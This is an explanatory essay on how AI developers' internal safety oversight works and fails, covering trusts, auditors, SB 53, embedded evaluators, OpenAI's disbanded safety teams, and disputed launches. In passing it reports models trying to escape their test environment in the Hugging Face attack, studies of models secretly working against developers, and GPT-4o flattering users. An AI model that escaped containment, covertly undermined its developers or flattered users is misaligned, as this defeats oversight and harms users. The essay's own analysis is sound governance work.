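Anthropic's trust works mainly by choosing directors. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and held a special class of shares that would eventually let them elect a majority of the board. They can therefore replace directors who oversee the chief executive, but they have no general power to stop a release.

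Choosing directors is a slow way to help an evaluator. A director appointed next spring can't help her with a launch nine days away. She benefits only if the current directors already take safety seriously, perhaps because they know who appointed them. The main exception is the trust's power to withhold approval from a Risk Report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing its competitors.

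Like Kolter, the trustees learn most of what they know from the company, and Anthropic's managers prepare their regular briefings. An outside review may be more valuable because managers did not write it.

The trust is also easier to weaken than OpenAI's committee in one respect. Anthropic's 2023 design allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That protects the company against trustees who behave badly, but it also allows such a majority to take away the trust's power to appoint directors if they lose patience with it.

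### An auditor who reports to the board

Directors don't have to rely on managers' reports if they have an internal auditor to check them. Schuett argued for this in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). The auditors could check a developer's risk management and hear concerns from employees who don't trust their managers.

If three managers stand between the evaluator and the board, and each passes on 70% of bad test results, the board learns of about 34% of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This can happen without dishonesty, since each manager may leave out what seems minor. If an auditor finds half of the omitted results and reports them to the board, the board learns of about 67%.

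Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits depend on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last may be the hardest problem at an AI developer. An auditor could confirm that the evaluator ran all 400 trials without noticing that the hidden instructions were far cruder than a real attacker's. An audit six months after a launch also can't prevent the harm from that launch, though it may improve the next one.

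Schuett argues that companies should begin with established practice even if it isn't enough. Most had not written such practice into their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on the involvement of internal auditors. Some of the seven may well have auditors for their accounts, but those auditors have no stated role in checking whether the company handles catastrophic risks properly.

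### Which duties bind

A legal duty applies even when a company's board chooses not to watch its executives closely. The main texts differ considerably in what they require and whether anyone can enforce them.

| Text | Duty | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Define "clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" | Only companies that sign, though the AI Act behind it applies to the others too |
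| California's SB 53, on frameworks | Publish and follow a framework that covers "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" | Yes, for large developers |
| California's SB 53, on staff | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| White House accord | Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | No |

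The European commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the system works. This division of roles is close to the three lines model. Signatories must also give the people in these roles adequate resources, a requirement that an understaffed team could cite when asking for more budget. But a company can meet the commitment without giving its evaluators a veto.

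SB 53 helps an evaluator who appeals to her company's safety framework, because it makes breaking the published framework illegal. Executives can still rewrite it, but they have to publish the new version and explain material changes, and the old version applies until they do. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, delaying a harmless product cost the company $5 million, so even a certain fine of $1 million would be cheaper than waiting. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. A possible fine of that size gives executives a much stronger reason to listen to the evaluator.

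Making promises enforceable can also encourage a company to promise less. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote for these laws. The new framework leaves out the *Preparedness Framework*'s commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level. It also makes consulting outsiders optional, and OpenAI applies it only "in some cases" to models used solely inside the company. The older, stronger *Preparedness Framework* remains in force, but the fines apply to breaches of the new one. An evaluator may still be better served by a narrow promise that a court will enforce, since executives can ignore a broader one that isn't enforceable.

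SB 53's protection for staff suits oversight teams unusually well because it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator might qualify, while an engineer who built the product and noticed a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and normally share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. An evaluator can therefore raise a concern with the board without going through a vice-president.

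But the danger has to be catastrophic, which the act defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assistant that leaks ten emails to a stranger, or serves customers worse in a dialect, falls far below that threshold. The evaluator would be protected for reporting those problems only if the company had also broken the act, or if some other law covered her.

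A company's own policy can fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* treats retaliation as misconduct and invites reports of intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such reports, but OpenAI can change the policy.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so an evaluator can't yet use one to support her case. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026, but it imposes no legal duty, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes its steps as voluntary. An evaluator can remind her chief executive that he signed the accord, but she can't sue the company for ignoring it.

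Regulators can also sue after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

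The suit names both the nonprofit and the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information. No court has tested the allegations. A case like this could help internal teams across the industry, because executives know that a lawyer might present an ignored memo in court. But executives might also respond by asking evaluators to put less in writing.

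### Data protection officers and Boeing's delegates

European law protects one kind of internal overseer more broadly than SB 53 does. Many organisations that handle personal data must have a data protection officer, who advises them on data protection law and monitors whether they obey it. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation must ensure that the officer "does not receive any instructions regarding the exercise of those tasks". It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organisation must involve the officer in data protection issues in good time and provide the necessary resources.

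If the evaluator had the status of a data protection officer, the vice-president couldn't tell her to leave the 31 failures out of her report, and the company couldn't punish her for including them. The vice-president could still launch the assistant, because a data protection officer has no veto.

A company can get around the protection against dismissal by claiming another reason. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, citing a restructuring. German law was stricter than the EU regulation and allowed dismissal only for a serious reason. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could keep its stricter rule, as long as companies could still remove an officer who was unfit for the job. AI developers often reorganise, so a rule that only forbids dismissing evaluators for their safety work might not protect many of them.

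The other duties need enforcement too. European data protection authorities surveyed these officers and their employers in 2023 and found that some officers lacked resources and some did not report to top management, which the regulation requires.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers, known as delegates, to do this on its behalf. A delegate who thinks an aircraft breaks the rules can refuse to approve it, a power that data protection officers lack. But Boeing pays its delegates, and in the 2000s the FAA let Boeing choose them and have them report to Boeing managers instead of directly to the FAA.

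Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A US House committee that investigated them disclosed a 2016 internal Boeing survey of delegates, the employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe part as a result. However, a regulator that relies on delegates to report pressure will miss a lot of it if more than a quarter are afraid to.

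Congress responded in 2020 by making it illegal for manufacturers' supervisors to interfere with delegates and by giving the FAA a say in who could become a delegate. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegates had reduced the opportunities for interference. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the delegate had found that the plane did not meet the standards.

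An evaluator would ideally have the delegate's power to refuse and the data protection officer's freedom from instructions. She would also need pay and job security that the product group can't affect. The United States can't copy the Boeing arrangement directly, because it has no regulator that certifies AI models before release and could delegate that power to her.

### Outsiders who work inside the company

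In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could read the same logs as internal evaluators, and they could also publish their findings, which internal evaluators' employment contracts probably forbid them to do.

Within a week, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture staff will have access "comparable to an employee's" and can verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

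Accenture has a conflict of interest similar to that of Boeing's delegates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose far more than the evaluation contract if it wrote an unfavourable report. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators.

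OpenAI took longer and agreed to less. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on the day California sued, names four assessors. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
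| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |

This is much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to raise a concern in confidence would have to be on the list already. OpenAI answered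 that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo's rules on publication are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

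The more important gap, in thezvi's view, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This check would help an internal team most, because it could reveal that managers had overruled the team or never consulted it. The assessors will instead study models and tests, which is valuable but overlaps with the team's existing work.

Internal staff also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. It told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the organisations that investigated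 the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but Balesni said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. SB 53 may not reassure them, because it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, and an embedded assessor is none of these. As the act is worded, an evaluator who found a catastrophic danger would be safer writing to the attorney general than answering an embedded assessor's question.

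## Central teams and embedded staff at AI developers

SB 53 may stop a company from punishing an evaluator for a safety report, but the company can still reorganise her team. For example, it could abolish the central safety team and move her, on the same pay, into the group that builds an email assistant. She would then hear about new features while the engineers were still designing them, but the product manager would write her performance review.

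OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have all broken up central teams. Companies tend to say that safety work belongs close to the people who build the products, while critics tend to reply that the company has got rid of an internal opponent, and both can be right about the same reorganisation.

### Hearing early and being free to object

Suppose a company's product groups create 20 serious faults in a year. Fifteen, such as an assistant forwarding emails without asking the user, would be easy to fix at the design stage. The other five are so fundamental that the company can fix them only by delaying a launch.

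Embedded specialists notice 80% of the easily fixed faults and 80% of the deep ones while the engineers are still designing. They get 12 easily fixed faults corrected. They also notice four of the five deep faults, but give way when the product managers they report to refuse a delay. Eight faults reach customers, including all five deep ones.

A central team that tests finished products also notices 80% of the faults, but by then every repair means a delay. If the company agrees to half of the delays the team requests, it fixes six of the simple faults and two of the deep ones.

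| Design | Faults that reach customers | Deep faults among them |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff only | 8 | 5 |
| Central team only | 12 | 3 |
| Both | 4.8 | 3 |

The central team lets more faults through but stops more of the deep ones, so it is the better choice if the deep faults are the dangerous ones. Having both works best, because the embedded specialists deal with the easily fixed faults before the central team has to argue about them. But the central team's results depend heavily on how often executives agree to the delays it requests. If they agreed to only one in ten, a central team on its own would leave more than 18 of the 20 faults in place.

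A central team may also notice dangers that no single product group can see. One group might let the assistant read email while another gives it a saved payment card. Each group's specialist could reasonably approve her own feature, but the two features together let a stranger spend the customer's money by sending an email, so someone has to be responsible for testing the combination.

A central team doesn't guarantee this wider view. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that the company compartmentalized the details of its safety procedures. Even while working there, this person could "never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

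Where oversight staff sit and whom they report to are separate decisions. NASA's engineering authorities attend a programme's daily meetings, but their superior and budget are outside the programme. Credit Suisse's risk team for Archegos, by contrast, belonged to the business it checked. An AI developer could seat an evaluator among the engineers and still have the head of safety decide her pay and promotion.

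### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's Ethical AI team remained in place but lost both of its leaders. Timnit Gebru, who led it with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. In February 2021 Google moved the team into a new centre for responsible AI, headed by Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president. The next day it fired Mitchell, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct.

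Microsoft made the argument for embedding to its Ethics and Society team, which helped product groups turn the company's principles into designs and had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, whom Microsoft laid off in March 2023. A Microsoft vice-president had told the team that the work was moving into the individual product groups, and that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

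Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, a central group that writes the company's rules, but had fewer people whose whole job was to help engineers follow them. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work across its product groups. That increase would support the company's account if those people had time for the work and could object to a design.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the team's members joined the company's generative AI product group, and others moved to its AI infrastructure group. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. They were well placed to hear about new products early, but many now worked for managers whose main job was to launch those products.

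### OpenAI's four teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to safely build AI smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* says OpenAI pledged the team 20% of its computing power, but the original promise covered only 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years.

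This wording matters at a fast-growing company. If a developer promises 20 of its 100 units of computing power and then doubles its capacity every year, those 20 units are only 2.5% of its capacity three years later. Superalignment may not have received even the narrower share. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it was promised.

OpenAI dissolved the team after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, even though Sutskever, a company co-founder, had helped lead it. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to product work.

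Superalignment was mainly a research group, however, so its closure did not directly remove a check on releases. According to the Russian news report *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* (Kommersant), OpenAI split its safety work in December 2023 between Superalignment, which worked on future superintelligent models, and Safety Systems, which dealt with misuse of existing models and products. Safety Systems continued after Superalignment closed.

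OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Brundage resigned in October 2024, partly because OpenAI restricted what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

OpenAI then disbanded Brundage's team. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him soon left too, telling colleagues that with Brundage and the team gone, she could work towards safe AGI more effectively elsewhere.

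Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. The company described the team's purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). A team with a task this broad can have trouble pointing to a particular decision that belongs to it. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 after 16 months, gave its members other roles and made Achiam "chief futurist". He announced in July that he was leaving.

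The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023, came closest to the evaluator's job. It tested whether new models could contribute to catastrophes, such as biological attacks or major cyberattacks, and designed ways to limit the danger. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Information reported that OpenAI moved him to work on reasoning in July 2024. The company called this a bigger role within research, but a person who saw the announcement thought it looked much less prominent than his old job.

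His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. About ten months after that became public, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, and he held the job for about five months. A head of safety who stays for less than a year, unlike the long-serving director of Naval Reactors, has little time to learn which warnings the company ignored before, or to build a record that makes executives trust the next warning.

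| Team | Task | Who led it | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to build AI smarter than people safely | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, and Jan Leike | Dissolved in May 2024, when both left | It would integrate the work across its research |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on preparation for AGI | Miles Brundage, senior adviser | Disbanded in October 2024, when he resigned | Other departments would take over the work |
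| Mission Alignment | Keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values | Joshua Achiam | Disbanded in February 2026 | Members had moved to other roles |
| Preparedness | Test for catastrophic risks and plan safeguards | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times | It had not disbanded the team, whose subject leaders reported to the head of safety |

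### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who was also responsible for research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, newly titled vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. On 12 July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported his departure. The news followed the reorganisation, but that doesn't prove the reorganisation caused him to leave.

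In a memo passage quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. He wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions."

Shorter release cycles make a late review harder to sustain. Two weeks of tests take up about 8% of a six-month cycle, but a third of a six-week one. An evaluator who arrives only at the end will either delay nearly every release or have to rush the tests. Working with the researchers from the start lets her test early versions of a model and run fewer tests at the end.

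Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety, so, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's engineer, she may neglect whichever is harder to measure. The pressure on her grows as releases speed up. However, she can order researchers to fix a fault, which a separate head of safety could not do. How she balances the two therefore depends heavily on what she is rewarded for by Chen, who is her manager according to aidatumpoint.

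TNW reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. It also reports that critics argue a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. The banks' experience supports that argument modestly at best.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays the reported explanation that OpenAI was simplifying its organisation before going public, and that Altman had asked staff to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on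 ChatGPT.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first repeated the Financial Times account without asking OpenAI for comment. TNW later added the company's denial and admitted it should have asked. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Nobody disputes that the work continues, with different senior people now handling different risks. No one appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study AI that can improve itself, one of the three subjects the spokesperson listed.

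The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI can fairly say that it still has one if the word means the people who do the work, but the Financial Times may be right if it means a unit with its own head who is responsible for every catastrophic risk. OpenAI's spokesperson named the executive above the subject leaders but did not name a head of Preparedness. A month earlier, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* had noted that the company still had a head of Preparedness.

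The arrangement was also not entirely new. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Either the team had already become less centralized by then, or OpenAI had reassembled it under Scandinaro before changing it again.

Which team the subject leaders belong to matters a great deal. TNW's original article placed them inside the teams that ship products. If that is right, a cybersecurity specialist who wants to delay a release may have to persuade her own boss. According to OpenAI, her boss is the head of safety, who can take her side against a product group. But Jain's own superior is also responsible for research.

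Splitting the work by subject can help, because experts on biological viruses and hacking need different skills and tests. Some dangers don't fit one subject, though. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a cybersecurity leader would naturally study the break-in, but it is less clear who would ask why the models had tried to escape from their test environment. Under OpenAI's description, Jain would have to make sure someone investigated that question.

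### Did the work survive?

A team can lose influence without being dissolved, as happened to some extent at Google, and its influence can also continue after the company dissolves it. Better evidence of influence than whether the team still exists would be how many people still do the work, whether they can object to a release, what they publish and how long they stay.

Headcount can overstate how much evaluation work a company does. If ten full-time evaluators move into product groups and each spends 40% of her time on evaluation, the company still employs ten evaluators but gets the work of four. The hours and computing power they have for each release would be a more useful measure. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's practices remained very rigorous and that the description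 was not very fair. OpenAI's Preparedness team existed then, so if the report was accurate, having a team had not protected the time for tests.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board could check whether staff can still object by comparing the Safety Advisory Group's records from the year before July 2026 with those from the year after. It could count how often specialists asked for a delay or a stronger safeguard, how often they got it, and how early they asked. A fall in objections would be hard to interpret by itself, because early advice may have removed the faults or the specialists may have given up. It would be more likely that they had given up if later tests and users also found more faults.

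The best evidence available to outsiders on this point is that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, after Preparedness reportedly ended. TNW points out that the company could evidently still hold back a model. But this was only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when executives were paying attention to safety. A better test would be how OpenAI responds to a worrying result in an ordinary month, just before an important launch.

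OpenAI has continued to publish, and its *Safety* page lists nine items between 7 October and 9 November 2026. They include a safety report on the new model GPT-6.1 Terra, an explanation of how the company detects misbehaviour in its models, and a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. One of the nine is a product announcement.

OpenAI's record of publishing safety reports was uneven while Preparedness was undisputedly in place. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. It did call deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long answers, a frontier model, but published the safety report weeks after releasing the product. Brundage's complaint about publishing restrictions is from the same period. The number of publications is therefore a weak guide to a team's freedom.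 Better evidence would be OpenAI publishing a result that embarrassed it before anyone outside had found the problem.

### Who left and who came back

Retention is the measure on which OpenAI looks worst. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. This was one critic's estimate, and "AGI safety" is vaguely defined, but loose counting alone can't explain a loss of nearly half.

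The company's own committees show a similar pattern. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included five of its technical leaders. By April 2025, only two of the five, the chief scientist and the head of security, still had the same or similar jobs. Mądry had moved to other work, and the other two had left the company.

More people left in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, they included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and, in 2025, chaired the Safety Advisory Group. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, in which case her resignation could end the team's work without anyone deciding to close it.

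OpenAI was also losing people outside its safety teams. TNW cites a Business Insider count of 12 executives who had left in 2026, including a finance and operations chief, and Axios reported that the chief revenue officer left after less than a year. A source told Axios that the exits were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Showing that OpenAI was driving out safety staff in particular would require comparing their departures with those of engineers and salespeople of similar rank and length of service. Ordinary turnover probably hurts an oversight team more than other teams, because so much of its influence depends on personal contacts and memory.

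David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in early October 2026 and gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports his argument that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough and needed safeguards closer to those of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. Robinson had turned test results into public documents, so he was well placed to compare the two. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6.1 Terra about three weeks after he resigned.

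Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, wrote that managers had objected to how he communicated with the outside assessor METR, but that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was actually fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Jasmine Wang, another of the three, who feared that more dismissals would follow.

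Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders accused the three researchers of a breach of trust that went beyond what their open letter described. The leaders gave no details of the breach and denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that keeping advanced models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

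The researchers' argument won at least a public endorsement after they had lost their jobs. If OpenAI acts on it, their work will still influence the company in a way that an organisation chart wouldn't show. But other researchers with unwelcome warnings will have noticed that they lost their jobs, whatever the true reason was, and may keep quiet.

Anthropic staff have sometimes spoken very openly about the danger of AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. It is a good sign that someone can say this and keep working there, but it doesn't show that he can stop a release. To judge that, an outsider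 would need to know who at Anthropic must approve releases, which was clearer when its policy gave that role to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's framework gives outsiders much less information about this.

Mądry's career suggests that influence can belong to a person rather than a team. After losing leadership of Preparedness in 2024, he left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful. On 19 October he announced his return, saying that AI had since entered a different phase of progress and that safety had to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to come back and work on how fast AI should advance and what that meant for OpenAI's strategy.

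Advising on which models to build and how quickly could give Mądry more influence than he had as the head of a team. He also appears to depend on Pachocki's and Altman's goodwill. None of them announced a formal title for him, and their posts did not show whether he had the authority to help an OpenAI evaluator who wanted to stop a release.

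## Who objected and who decided in contested AI releases

An evaluator who wants to know whether anyone would support her in a dispute could look at how AI developers have handled earlier ones. For each dispute, she would ask who raised the concern, what evidence they had, who made the decision, what the company would have lost by waiting, and who outside the company was urging caution. Developers publish some of the evidence, but they seldom name the people who disagreed, and they usually write that "we" made the decision without specifying who that was.

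### Two launches of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date in advance and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The Preparedness team had about a week to test for catastrophic risks. One member told the newspaper that a week had been enough, but the timing was "squeezed". OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff.

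These employees complained that they had too little time, not that executives had dismissed a dangerous test result. Executives can easily reject such a complaint because a team that runs out of time has less evidence to show them. If a fault appears once in 500 conversations, a team that can try 1,000 conversations has an 86% chance of seeing it at least once, while a team with time for only 200 has a 33% chance.

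According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Before the launch, some of the experts who test new models by talking to them had said that this one "felt" slightly off. None had specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

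Automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch. It later called this "the wrong call", but did not say who had made it.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. Suppose flattery raises the share of conversations that users rate highly from 70% to 74%, but does serious harm in one conversation in a thousand. Even if every harmed user gave a bad rating, the 74% would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Many harmed users might instead give a good rating, since people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so one such conversation per thousand users would mean 500,000 a week.

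The testers also had no recognised right to stop the launch. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track overall progress than to block launches, and it had no launch test for sycophancy.

OpenAI began to restore the old version on Monday 28 April and then changed its rules. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block it. It also said it would block launches because of testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It planned to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. These changes gave testers' impressions formal weight, as staff at other companies gained influence during crises, but OpenAI did not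 say who could block a launch.

Outside pressure probably played no part in the original decision, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. Later, in October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, claiming among other things that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and so reinforced users' delusions, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

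### The adult mode and its critics

OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The people who opposed it had numbers to support their objections, whereas the testers in April 2025 had little more than a feeling.

Without warning his staff, Altman announced on X in October 2025 that OpenAI planned an erotic mode. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a board of outside advisers on wellbeing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, states that these advisers objected unanimously when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026. They said erotic conversations might make users emotionally dependent and minors would find ways to get in. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

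Some of the strongest evidence against the feature was that the system meant to keep children out had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have given up to 12 million of them access to erotic chats, although many would never have tried to start one. Employees also warned of compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and damage to users' real relationships. In the feature's favor, Altman had reportedly suggested that it would increase growth and revenue.

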